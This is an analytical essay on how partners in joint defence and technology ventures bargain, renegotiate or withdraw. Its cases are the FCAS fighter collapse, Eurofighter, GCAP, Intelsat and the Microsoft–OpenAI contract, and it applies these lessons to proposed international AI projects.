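Emmanuel Macron and Angela Merkel launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017. Airbus and France's Dassault Aviation agreed at the Berlin air show in 2018 to develop the aircraft jointly (Aviation Week, *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce*, 2026), and Spain joined in 2019. The plan combined a crewed fighter with drones and a secure network called the combat cloud. Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, puts the cost at €100 billion. The first aircraft would have entered service around 2040, replacing French Rafales and German and Spanish Eurofighters.

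Dassault was to lead on the fighter and Airbus on the drones and the network. The three countries had agreed to split workshare, the portion of design and production that goes to each country's industry, into roughly equal thirds. Airbus, Dassault's rival, represented two of the three customers, Germany and Spain. The companies disagreed about how much authority the lead on the fighter gave Dassault, which wanted to choose suppliers and settle design questions itself. Airbus feared that it would become a subcontractor on an aircraft for which its governments were paying most of the cost.

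They also quarrelled over know-how. Dassault had learned from earlier aircraft how to design flight controls and other critical systems, and it did not want to share those methods with a competitor. Germany wanted enough access to maintain and modify an aircraft it had helped to fund. This dispute delayed the main design contract, worth about €3.2 billion, until December 2022.

The truce lasted until mid-2025. Dassault then made an aggressive push for more control, according to Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*. German press reports put the French demand at about 80% of the work on the jet. The two air forces also wanted different aircraft. France needed one that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said Germany needed neither capability and questioned whether its air force needed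 a new crewed fighter.

In March 2026 the governments appointed a French and a German mediator, who failed to find a compromise. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, kept insisting that his firm could do the job alone and opposed a "co-managed" project. Merz and Macron concluded at a summit in Montenegro that they could not break the deadlock, and their officials announced on 8 June that the two countries would drop the joint aircraft.

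The French and German governments both blamed the companies. A German official told AFP that the firms would be unable to agree, and a French official regretted "the inability of the industrial partners to reach an agreement" (*France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project*, 2026). Spain's defence minister, Margarita Robles, said industrial interests had prevailed over European security (Space War, *Spanish firms ready to build new fighter jet after failed project*). This explanation suits politicians who had promised to save the project. Merz's doubts about the aircraft suggest that Germany had less reason to force a settlement than the official account implies.

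The FCAS partners stopped after spending 4% or less of the expected €100 billion cost. Space War's *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040* reports that the French defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, put the spending at €2.5 billion over eight years and said almost all of it would help France keep working on a fighter through 2040. Tech Times' *Germany Kills €100 Billion FCAS Fighter at ILA Berlin* (2026) gives a total of €4 billion and notes that nobody had built a prototype. The two figures may cover different budgets.

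In Vernon's sequence, one side builds and the other then rewrites the terms. The FCAS partners, by contrast, were bargaining over who would end up with the skills and contracts before they had built anything. Each firm could see that terms accepted at the design stage would weaken it later, and it would lose little money by leaving because so little had been spent.

The network will continue. The German official described it as a "nervous system" linking aircraft, drones and other equipment, and called it the real core of FCAS. Rinke reports that negotiators also wanted to keep the name, so that Macron would not have to declare the whole project dead.

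### Where the three countries stand

Airbus proposed a replacement within days. On 10 June it announced "Team Gen 6", an alliance with the missile maker MBDA and six German firms, including the engine maker MTU and the electronics company Hensoldt. They asked the German government to award contracts by the second half of 2026. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, called the plan one possibility, alongside buying more American F-35s or joining another country's programme.

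By autumn the leading alternative was the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), in which Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter for 2035. In October the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signalled that Germany could join. Großwald's *Burnham Offers Germany a Route Into GCAP With Italy and Japan* (2026) reports that Berlin agreed to explore the idea but called this "neither a decision nor a pre-decision". By early November Pistorius wanted to know quickly whether the partners would take Germany and on what terms, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 181 · GCAP* (2026).

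Satam (2026) reports in *German Airbus Workers and Lawmakers Push Back Against Joining GCAP* that the works council at Airbus's Manching site rejects GCAP and wants a national fighter that foreign partners could join later. Volker Mayer-Lay, who reports on the air force for the German parliament, prefers a project with Spain and Sweden. Internal government papers had already warned that Germany might get a subordinate industrial role in GCAP. Airbus had similarly worried about being subordinate to Dassault.

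France is going ahead without Germany. It plans to start a prototype phase in 2027 and to develop the production aircraft from 2029, and the press is still discussing Sweden and India as partners, according to Lausson (2026) in *Successeur du Rafale*. Trappier expects the aircraft between 2033 and 2035. These dates look optimistic, because the Rafale took 15 years to get from its demonstrator's first flight in 1986 to service in 2001. Trappier would offer other countries cooperation but not joint development, according to Boursorama's *Super Rafale* (2026), yet he told the French Senate in July that he regretted the end of FCAS, according to Public Sénat's *Avion de combat du futur* (2026). The two positions are consistent if he wanted a joint project that Dassault led. In the meantime, France is speeding up work on an improved Rafale with accompanying drones, which should serve well into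 the 2030s, according to Newdick (2026) in *France Accelerates Rafale F5 Upgrade After Collapse Of FCAS Next-Gen Fighter Project*.

Spain has the fewest choices. Its government immediately said it would look for alternatives, according to RTVE's *España apuesta por buscar alternativas para el proyecto de cazas europeos* (2026), and it is staying in the combat cloud. Fernández's *Espanya continuarà creant un núvol de combat aeri* (2026) reports that the defence ministry has also been in contact with Sweden. In July the ministry announced more than €1 billion to preserve the skills of firms such as Indra and Airbus while it negotiated with Germany over a new fighter, according to Pita's *Defensa lanza un plan de transición de 1.000 millones para la industria* (2026). Six Spanish companies had warned in June that uncertainty threatened their knowledge and supply chains.

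### France had done this before

In the early 1980s France negotiated with Britain, West Germany, Italy and Spain over what became the Eurofighter Typhoon. France wanted an 8.5-tonne aircraft, Britain wanted an 11-tonne one, and West Germany proposed 9.5 tonnes. A light aircraft suited French carriers and Dassault's export customers. The other countries even agreed, West Germany reluctantly, that Dassault should be the prime contractor. In August 1985 Émile Blanc, the head of the French arms procurement agency, asked the defence minister for permission to withdraw and received it. The remaining four countries built the Typhoon, and France built the Rafale.

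The concession on leadership is relevant to the FCAS dispute. Airbus might have met all of Dassault's demands in 2026 and still lost it as a partner if France thought the compromise aircraft was the wrong one.

Andrew Moravcsik's study of European arms projects between 1975 and 1985, *Armaments Among Allies* (1993), explains their success or failure through domestic interests, above all those of the large arms firms. Dassault had a great deal to lose from a joint fighter, because it would have had to share sales with partners and there might have been fewer sales to share. Between 1960 and 1995 it exported 1,717 of the 2,841 combat aircraft it built, or 60%, compared with 26% for the Jaguar, Tornado and Eurofighter, the three joint aircraft that Britain helped to build.

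Exports are what make independence affordable. Moravcsik described the trade-off in an article for the journal *Survival*: without large exports, the more of a weapon a country makes at home, the more each one costs. A rule of thumb in defence economics gives a rough idea of the price. If developing an aircraft alone costs C, then N partners together spend about C√N, because coordination is expensive, and each pays

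C/√N.

With three equal partners, each pays 58% of C. If C is €30 billion, a country that leaves pays €30 billion instead of €17.3 billion. If each exported aircraft contributes €40 million towards development, the country would have to export about 320 more aircraft than its share of the joint programme's exports to break even. That is a lot, but Dassault has sold on this scale before. A country might also accept a loss in return for an aircraft that fits its own needs.

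But firms don't always get what they want. British governments repeatedly chose collaboration while their manufacturers were lobbying for national designs. In France, arms firms and procurement officials had much closer ties. Blanc had attended the same two engineering schools as Serge Dassault, and later ran Snecma, the state-owned engine maker. To overrule Dassault, a French government would have needed its own experts to disagree with the firm.

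A strong firm can also weaken a programme without leaving it. France and Britain completed the Jaguar together, so it would look like a success in a count of exits. But Dassault took over the French partner, Breguet, and promoted its own Mirage F1 instead. The British side negotiated all four Jaguar export contracts against stiff French opposition. Jaguar exports eventually reached 192 aircraft, compared with 457 for the Mirage F1.

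### Six departures and near-departures

The next table compares FCAS and the Eurofighter disputes with three programmes in which one country was clearly in charge.

| Country and programme | Outside option | Stated or reported reason | What happened to assets and partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Eurofighter, 1985 | Strong, since Dassault was already building a demonstrator | It needed a lighter aircraft | The other four continued, and France developed the Rafale |
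| Germany, Eurofighter, 1992–96 | Weak, mainly imports or a simpler aircraft | Cost, and the end of the Cold War | It stayed with a smaller order and kept most of its work |
| India, fighter with Russia, 2018 | Imports, and a national design still on paper | Cost, performance and access to technology | India had spent about $295 million on design, and Russia continued alone |
| Turkey, F-35, 2019 (expelled) | An early national design | The US said Turkey's new Russian air-defence system would endanger the jet's secrets | The US kept Turkey's jets and moved its work elsewhere |
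| Indonesia, South Korea's KF-21, 2025 (reduced role) | Imports | Lack of money | South Korea accepted about 600 billion won instead of 1.6 trillion and will transfer less technology |
| France and Germany, FCAS, 2026 | Strong for France, less certain for Germany | Their firms could not agree | The network continues, and each country seeks a new fighter |

India and Indonesia were junior partners paying for access to technology, and neither could have built the aircraft alone. India decided that it was not getting enough for its money. Indonesia fell years behind with its payments, and the new terms reduced both what it owed and the technology it would receive. A member of a shared AI project might similarly accept less access in return for a lower bill.

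The US expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme even though Turkish firms made about 900 parts for the aircraft and American officials expected to spend $500–600 million on replacing them. This work protected Turkey less than a hostage should, because other companies could learn to make the parts. It did give Turkey some time, as Turkish factories kept supplying the programme while replacement suppliers prepared to take over.

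### Workshare rules and the price of leaving

The Eurofighter partners linked each country's workshare to the number of aircraft it promised to buy. At first Britain and Germany each planned to take 250 aircraft and 33% of the work, while Italy would get 21% and Spain 13%. After the Cold War, Germany considered leaving and then cut its planned order to 140. The other countries had also trimmed their orders, but by much less, so Germany's workshare should have fallen sharply. Germany wanted to keep about 30%. The partners settled the dispute in January 1996, when Germany agreed to add 40 aircraft to its order.

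| | Britain | Germany | Italy | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned orders before the settlement | 232 | 140 | 121 | 87 |
| Share of all orders | 40% | 24% | 21% | 15% |
| Share after Germany added 40 aircraft | 37% | 29% | 20% | 14% |

This rule rewards a country for promising to buy more aircraft than it needs, because it gets the work years before the last bills are due. By 2011 the four countries had contracted for 472 of the 620 aircraft they had planned. Germany had ordered 143 of its 180, almost exactly the number it had wanted before the settlement.

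Dividing work by nationality instead of skill is also expensive. Britain's spending on Typhoon rose £3.5 billion above plan. The National Audit Office's *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011) attributes £2.2 billion of that largely to inefficient joint management, obligations to partners and complex technology, made worse by rigid workshare. The £2.2 billion does not isolate the effect of workshare, since a national aircraft would have been complex too. All four countries had to approve key decisions, and some upgrades took up to seven years to agree and deliver. Jointly supplied spares ran short, so the Royal Air Force had to take parts from some Typhoons to keep others flying.

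Smaller orders made each aircraft more expensive. Britain's development bill was £6.7 billion regardless of how many aircraft it bought. That was £29 million per aircraft for the 232 Britain had planned, and £42 million for the 160 it ordered. Britain's total cost per aircraft, including production, rose by 75%.

Partners that fear such losses want penalties for withdrawal. Under the Eurofighter agreements, a country that left or cut its order could owe the others compensation. By most accounts Britain had wanted strict terms to keep Germany in the programme, and the same terms later bound Britain. In 2003 a member of parliament asked what financial penalties Britain might face over the third batch (Hansard, *HC Deb 13 November 2003 vol 413 cc432-3W*, 2003). Britain later ordered from that batch, but the Public Accounts Committee (2011) could not tell whether it had bought the last 16 aircraft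 because the air force needed them or because the contract required it.

Britain cut its commitment from 232 aircraft to 160 in two ways, without leaving the programme. According to FlightGlobal, it removed 24 aircraft from its total by arranging a sale of 72 to Saudi Arabia, and said it would not honour its commitment to a final 48. An export sale can release a member from its promise without hurting the other members, because the factories still get the work.

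A penalty for leaving can be too high as well as too low. Suppose a country still owes 10 for aircraft now worth only 7 to it, so it would gain 3 by leaving.

| Loss to the others if it leaves | Penalty | What the country does | Effect on the whole group, compared with the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Leaves | Loses 2 |
| 5 | 4 | Stays | No loss |
| 2 | 4 | Stays | Loses 1 |
| 2 | 2 | Leaves and pays | No loss |

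A penalty equal to the harm that leaving does to the others gives the right result in both cases. Such a penalty is hard to set in advance because the harm changes as the project proceeds. In the third row, the partners could agree to release the country for a payment of between 2 and 3. If they don't, they keep an unwilling partner that still has a vote. Under Typhoon's unanimity rule, such a partner could harm the others by delaying upgrades it did not want to pay for.

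The F-35 programme used a different incentive, making foreign firms compete for work instead of guaranteeing them fixed shares of it. The US has ordered about 80% of the aircraft and has by far the most influence over the programme, according to the National Audit Office's *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025). Britain is one of eight partners and buys under 5% of the aircraft, yet British firms make at least 15% of each one by value. The National Audit Office's *MoD must address deficiencies in F-35 fighter jet programme* puts the resulting contracts at £22 billion so far and links these benefits to Britain's early commitment.

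Ethan Kapstein's *Capturing Fortress Europe* argues that the Pentagon designed this arrangement to win the European market when Europeans were building three fighters of their own, and compares the offer to a Trojan horse. On this reading, the US shared work partly to weaken its allies' outside options. Long membership of joint programmes can weaken a country's outside options even when nobody intends it. The Spanish manufacturer CASA, for example, gradually lost its ability to integrate a whole aircraft as Spain specialised in parts of shared ones.

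### Britain, Italy and Japan

Britain, Italy and Japan launched GCAP in December 2022. The House of Commons Defence Committee warned in *Global Combat Air Program GCAP* (2025) that the programme would have to avoid the mistakes of Typhoon to arrive on time and on budget. Unlike FCAS, GCAP has a company jointly owned by its main manufacturers. BAE Systems, Leonardo and Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement each hold a third of Edgewing, which is responsible for designing the aircraft. Edgewing's first chief executive was Italian, and a Japanese official led the agency through which the governments run the programme.

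On 3 July 2026 the governments gave Edgewing a £4.6 billion contract for 18 months of work, according to *Multibillion-dollar contract secures 'major step forward' for GCAP fighter jet* (Kington, 2026). This was later than expected. The analyst Trevor Taylor had told UK Parliament that formal development would begin in 2025 and would need a firm commitment on costs, but Britain delayed its defence spending plan. The partners had to keep the firms working with a temporary £686 million contract, which ran out on 30 June. Japan's prime minister reportedly threatened to cancel a visit to Britain if it did not promise the money. Britain published its plan on 30 June and allotted £8.6 billion over four years, compared with the £6 billion that firms had expected.

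Japan's threat worked without any formal penalty, although the British government had its own reasons to pay. Britain had reason to take Japan's anger seriously because Japan wants the aircraft by 2035 and would suffer from a delay.

In April 2025 Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, accused Britain of not fully sharing GCAP technology with Italy and Japan. This resembles the dispute over know-how between Dassault and Airbus, except that Britain was not asking to run the project alone. It is too early to conclude that Edgewing solved the problem, because GCAP is only four years old, and FCAS was also still going at that age despite a dispute over know-how.

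In July 2026 Canada became the first observer of the GCAP fighter programme. *Canada becomes first observer to British-Italian-Japanese GCAP fighter project* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that Canada gets what the partners call "enhanced insight" into the aircraft, the programme's management and its industrial arrangements, but has no part in decisions. In effect, Canada can decide later whether to join while committing little now.

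Germany wants more than that, but the partners have already divided much of the work. Merz acknowledged in October that they had made substantial progress in assigning industrial roles, according to EconoTimes' *Merz Weighs German Role in Japan, Italy and Britain's GCAP Project* (2026). The Financial Times reported in November that Crosetto had resisted full German membership. Italy denied this, according to Kington's *Italy backs rapid German membership path into GCAP fighter program* (2026). Italy had proposed that Germany start as an observer, but said this was meant to speed up full membership, according to D'Urso's *Italy Backs Germany's GCAP Full Membership Ambitions* (2026).

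By the square-root rule, a fourth equal partner would cut each country's development costs from 58% to 50% of the cost of going alone. The existing partners would have to weigh that saving against the delay and the work their own firms would lose. Each contract they sign weakens Germany's bargaining position, which may be why Pistorius wants a quick answer.

### Does the partner best able to go alone leave?

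French behaviour suggests that countries are more likely to leave when they can build a fighter alone. France left a swing-wing aircraft project with Britain in 1967, while Dassault was developing one of its own, and left the Eurofighter talks in 1985 with a demonstrator under construction. FCAS may not fit this pattern. Vautrin called the French firms the only team in Europe able to build a fighter entirely independently, but both governments agreed to end the programme, and Lausson describes what happened as Germany's withdrawal. If Germany was the one that left, the country less able to build a fighter alone withdrew, as Germany has not put a fighter of its own into service since the Second World War.

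Britain is the clearest example of a country that might have built its own fighter, at great expense, but chose joint programmes instead. It had a large aircraft industry, and BAE's predecessor flew a demonstrator in 1986 that led to the Typhoon. Yet Britain stayed in Eurofighter, joined the F-35 as a partner and then helped to found GCAP. British governments could overrule their manufacturers, and withdrawal penalties made leaving Typhoon more expensive, so the ability to build a fighter alone is not enough to predict whether a country will leave a joint programme.

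The US, Russia and South Korea do not fit the claim either. Each could do without its partners but stayed, while weaker countries left, paid less or lost their place. All three led their programmes, so they had little to gain by leaving. A better generalisation may be that a country able to build alone stays if it is in charge and is more likely to leave if it has to share control with near-equals.

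That version fits more of the cases, but it comes from those same cases, so they can't be used to test it. The three French examples all involve Dassault, so they are not independent and could reflect the habits of one unusually successful exporter and its government. GCAP will provide some new evidence, particularly if Britain's industry becomes much stronger than its partners' or Germany joins and asks for a leading role.

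Applying this record to AI is speculative. MacAskill's draft treaty, with its American majority, looks more like the F-35 than FCAS. If such a project followed the pattern of the fighter programmes, the US would be more likely to set its terms than to leave, and the smaller members would be the ones to complain about access to technology. EFAI has no dominant member, so it is closer to FCAS and GCAP. Its commitment to open science should leave its members less know-how to fight over. A quarrel like Dassault's could still start if one country's leading AI company decided it could build the same system alone and persuaded its government to agree.

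Partners might also leave an AI project later than they left fighter programmes. Fighter partners with a good outside option left early, before the largest bills arrived. A country that left FCAS took home some designs but still faced many years of work before it could fly an aircraft. If a member of an AI project held the finished weights, it could use them the day it left, so it would have more reason to stay until the others had paid for training.

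## How have Intelsat and Microsoft–OpenAI changed their terms as members grew?

Dissatisfied governments in the fighter programmes mostly left, paid less or stayed and complained. Intelsat's members instead rewrote the central terms of their partnership and stayed together, as did Microsoft and OpenAI. Intelsat's founders set it up in 1964 to own and run a global communications satellite network, and promised from the start to renegotiate. Microsoft and OpenAI have revised their contract several times since 2019 as their needs changed.

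### A first deal that favoured the US

The US could have built the network alone. COMSAT, a private company Congress had created for the purpose, raised $200 million in an oversubscribed share sale and ordered the first satellite before any other country had signed. According to *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology.

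The US shared the project for political reasons. It wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the space race and influence in developing countries, and imposing a network on other countries would have served both goals less well. It also needed other countries to build ground stations or allow American ones. In Nash's terms, the US had a strong outside option, but the joint value was higher.

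The founders were the US, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. They divided the votes according to expected use of the satellites, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which helped the US because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The US began with 60.1%. Later members could receive at most 17% between them, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion, but the US would always keep at least 50.5%. (Cutting 60.1% by 17% gives 49.9%, so the founders either guaranteed the minimum separately or started the US at nearer 61%.)

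COMSAT managed the network, but the US could not decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes on top of the US share. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the US had to win over at least one European country. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra votes required fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. If Canada, Japan and Australia all backed the US, the Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them.

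Members made most decisions unanimously, so the formal votes may understate the allies' influence. They also got free access to all the inventions and technical data. Their firms received contracts in proportion to their countries' investment, but only if the firms matched competitors on price and quality. The Typhoon's rigid workshare had no such condition.

### A promise to renegotiate

To get the interim agreements signed quickly, the US promised to negotiate definitive terms later, though it expected those to be less favourable to it. These agreements limited how far the definitive terms could depart from the interim ones. The system had to remain a single global one, open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union. The definitive terms had to protect members' investments and give every member some part in making policy.

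Talks began in February 1969, the year the satellites first covered every continent. Japan and Australia proposed the compromise that became the basis of the final agreement. The members agreed on the text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973.

| | Interim terms, 1964 | Definitive terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| US votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | At most 40%, however much it used the system |
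| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Regional satellite systems | Forbidden | Possible after a set procedure |

Nash's formula does not easily explain why the US gave up its majority. The allies' outside options may have improved by 1969, since they had been receiving American technical data for five years, but they had no rival system ready to launch. A better explanation is that the US had accepted less control later in exchange for starting early. As in Thomas and Worrall's model, the parties expected the shift from the beginning, so the 1973 terms do not show that the US lost a struggle.

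That does not explain why the US kept its promise. It probably did so because breaking the promise would have destroyed much of what Washington wanted from Intelsat. With few foreign members, the network would have carried less traffic and earned the US little goodwill. The US therefore still had much to gain from cooperation after the satellites were in orbit.

### What adjustable shares could do

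The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) tied each member's investment share to its percentage of total satellite use, subject to a small minimum. This share determined how much capital the member supplied and how much of Intelsat's assets it owned.

Suppose the US accounts for 40% of use. If the other members' traffic doubles and American traffic stays the same, the US share falls to 40/160, or 25%, and the other members supply three-quarters of the next round of capital without anyone having to reopen the treaty. If the US share instead rose to 50%, the US would supply half of the capital but still have no more than 40% of the votes. In the Assembly of Parties, which considered general policy, each state had one vote, and substantive decisions needed two-thirds of those voting.

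The US share of the votes therefore started at 60.1%, fell towards 50.5% as countries joined, and dropped to 40% or less in 1973. From then on, the US investment share would fall whenever other members' traffic grew faster.

Intelsat's system for setting shares was harder to manipulate than the Eurofighter's, which rewarded promises to buy aircraft. An Intelsat member that wanted a bigger share had to use the satellites and pay for them.

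The weakness of basing capital obligations on use is that use measures how much a member wants the service, not how well it could manage without it. A country that launched its own satellites would send less traffic through Intelsat and would then have to supply less capital. The rule that adapted Intelsat to growth therefore also made it easy for members to leave gradually.

A member could also withdraw completely, and the Assembly could treat a state that had broken its obligations as having withdrawn. Under the treaty, each member's financial interest was its investment share applied to a valuation of Intelsat, so the parties had a starting figure when a member left.

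The US had wanted to keep the ban on regional systems. The treaty kept the aim of a single global system, but when a member planned a separate one, the Assembly's findings were only recommendations. Intelsat still had almost no competition in international satellites for more than a decade. Its Soviet rival, Intersputnik, remained small.

Intelsat then faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s and from regional ones, such as Eutelsat and Arabsat, in the 1980s. In the 1990s it lost ordinary telephone calls to fibre-optic cables. It had to cut prices in rich countries and, because the treaty required the same rates for everyone, in poor countries too, where it could otherwise have charged much more. The end of the Cold War also removed much of Washington's political reason for supporting Intelsat.

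By then the rich members had alternatives as good as what Intelsat could offer. Adjustable shares could divide the cost of a useful system fairly, but that did not make members need it. Bargaining is only part of the explanation for the restructuring, which ITSO, the surviving treaty organisation, attributes to regulatory as well as competitive pressure.

In 2001 the members turned Intelsat into a private company and kept ITSO to supervise its public-service duties. ITSO has 149 member states, which pay nothing to belong. Under a 2012 amendment, if the company goes bankrupt or gives up its assigned frequencies, states may authorise only successors that accept public-service duties. The satellite operator SES bought Intelsat in 2025, and Intelsat's duties continue. States can evidently give up ownership of a shared system while keeping guaranteed access, at least when the system carries telephone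 calls.

### Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, 2019–23

OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory and later created a for-profit subsidiary, in which Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Much of the public information about the early terms comes from a lawsuit against both companies by Elon Musk, an early OpenAI donor. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had also supplied cloud computing and custom-built supercomputers. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Microsoft received OpenAI's know-how and an exclusive licence in return, while OpenAI kept the right to sell its own technology.

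Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had a comfortable alternative to their partnership in 2019. Microsoft's technology chief was "very, very worried" about rivals' progress in AI, as Confino reports in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (2024). OpenAI needed a great deal of money, and Nadella testified that nobody else would provide it. Windows Central describes emails in which Microsoft worried that OpenAI might move to Amazon and disparage Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Nadella's testimony and the emails could both be true if Amazon was willing to sell OpenAI computing time but nobody else would invest on Microsoft's scale.

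By April 2022 Nadella was worried about depending on OpenAI. He wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, which had supplied IBM's PC software and then outgrown IBM. GeekWire reports that he called the investment a "one-way door", because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI. It had to divert scarce computing power from its own researchers. Investments this specific to one partnership expose a partner to hold-up, and Nadella said he had wanted access to OpenAI's intellectual property as protection.

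A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. A footnote provided for that figure to rise 20% a year from 2025, which would roughly double it in four years. Nadella pointed out in court that the return could have been zero.

The most unusual term let OpenAI alone decide when it had achieved AGI. People saw this as a way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights (Fortune, 2025), and Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Microsoft had also agreed not to pursue AGI without OpenAI, which limited its ability to prepare an alternative (TechRepublic, *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*).

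The invented figures below show why such a clause matters even before anyone uses it. The partnership is worth 100 in both rows.

| If the partners split up | OpenAI could make | Microsoft could make | Nash gives OpenAI | Nash gives Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft keeps its rights | 40 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| OpenAI first declares AGI and ends them | 60 | 10 | 75 | 25 |

OpenAI could demand the better terms as long as it was able to make a plausible declaration, even if it never made one. The threat would be weaker if Microsoft expected a court to overturn the declaration, but it would grow as the models improved, which is also when Microsoft's licence would become most valuable.

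### The rewrites of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity and took a right of first refusal instead, so OpenAI had to offer it the business first. Microsoft announced a much broader agreement on 28 October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and the latest public amendment on 27 April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

| | Deals of 2019–23 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
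|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Microsoft commits $13 billion | Microsoft holds about 27%, and OpenAI will buy another $250 billion of Azure services | OpenAI keeps sharing revenue through 2030, up to a cap, but Microsoft stops sharing revenue with OpenAI |
| Exclusivity | Exclusive licence for Microsoft | The licence stays exclusive, and OpenAI sells API access almost only on Azure, until AGI | OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud |
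| Rights to models and products | Licence and know-how | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| AGI | OpenAI decides alone | An independent panel must verify it | It no longer affects OpenAI's payments |

An API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model. The October deal exempted only American national-security customers from the Azure rule.

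Each company gained freedom in October 2025. OpenAI could buy computing power anywhere without asking Microsoft first, develop some products with others, and release models with open weights if they met certain criteria. It also won Microsoft's support for turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had verified AGI, its models would have to stay within size limits, but these were well above the size of the systems developers then used to train leading models.

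Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods was more limited and would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. A partner would need these methods to build the next model itself, so the companies shared the current product more generously than the knowledge they would need to replace each other.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, nearly four times Microsoft's total commitment. In a joint statement that day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the exclusive licence, the revenue share and the procedure for AGI were unchanged. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

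Two months later, the companies changed the terms they had just reaffirmed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that in the April amendment, Microsoft gave up exclusivity in exchange for no longer having to pay OpenAI a share of revenue when it resold OpenAI's products. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison (2026) concludes from this wording that the AGI clause no longer applies. The expert panel's role in deciding when the payments should stop had lasted six months.

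The Standard says The Information reported a $38 billion cap on those payments, but Reuters could not verify the figure at the time. The cap benefits OpenAI if its revenue grows quickly, and dropping the AGI condition benefits Microsoft if AGI arrives before 2030.

### Did the stronger partner win?

OpenAI now had much better alternatives, since it could raise money and rent computers from Microsoft's largest rivals. If nothing else had changed, Nash's formula would predict a clear shift in OpenAI's favour.

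But Microsoft's alternatives had also improved. It introduced its own leading-edge models in June 2026, as Sweezy (2026) reports in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. It had also invested in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and recorded a $3.2 billion gain on that stake in the quarter that ended in June (Microsoft, 2026). When both sides' outside options rise equally, the split under Nash's formula stays the same, but the joint surplus shrinks. If a partnership is worth 100 and each side's outside option rises from 10 to 40, both still receive 50, but the surplus falls from 80 to 20. We would expect this to produce a looser partnership without a clear winner, and the last two agreements look more like that than like a victory for OpenAI.

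Microsoft's percentage of OpenAI also fell, because new investors bought in. It held 32.5% before the funding rounds that preceded the October deal, 27% after them, and about 25% in June 2026. The 27% stake was worth $135 billion at the October valuation. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion, so a 25% stake would be worth about $213 billion, more than the larger stake was worth in October.

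Microsoft's business has meanwhile become more dependent on OpenAI. In its annual report, Microsoft (2026) put its revenue from OpenAI at $24.1 billion for the year to June, about 7% of its total. In the latest quarter it was $10 billion, or nearly 11%, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports an analysis of OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue. Microsoft would struggle to replace this revenue, even though it may now be able to replace OpenAI's models.

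OpenAI's need for money is the strongest alternative to bargaining power as an explanation for the rewrites. It restructured partly to raise more capital, and it filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. A fixed cap on what it owed Microsoft and no pending dispute over AGI would make the company easier for investors to value. However, investors willing to replace a partner's money are also an outside option, so financing and bargaining power are hard to separate here. Financing probably explains the timing better than it explains what each side conceded.

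Regulation also mattered, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the restructuring of a company under a non-profit's control. Personal conflict seems less important. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and soon reinstated him, which may have encouraged Microsoft to develop alternatives. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Nadella later called OpenAI "amateur city" in testimony that touched on the affair. But the main changes to the terms came about two years after the dismissal, when Altman and Nadella were still in charge.

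### Renegotiating with and without a court

Microsoft and OpenAI could not walk away freely, because each could sue the other for breaking the contract. This changes the starting point for Nash's formula to what each company would receive under the existing contract. Suppose that contract would bring each company 40, and new terms would raise the total from 80 to 100. Each can insist on the 40 it already has, so they split the extra 20 equally and receive 50 each. Even if OpenAI could make 60 by ignoring the contract, it could not use 60 as its outside option if a court would make it pay for the breach. OpenAI therefore had to give Microsoft something in return for ending exclusivity.

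States in a shared AI project might have no such protection. If so, we can infer that a member able to make 60 by breaking the agreement could demand at least 60 to stay, whatever it had signed. Microsoft and OpenAI are an example of how two companies can loosen a contract, but they are weak evidence that a government would pay its partners to release it from a treaty.

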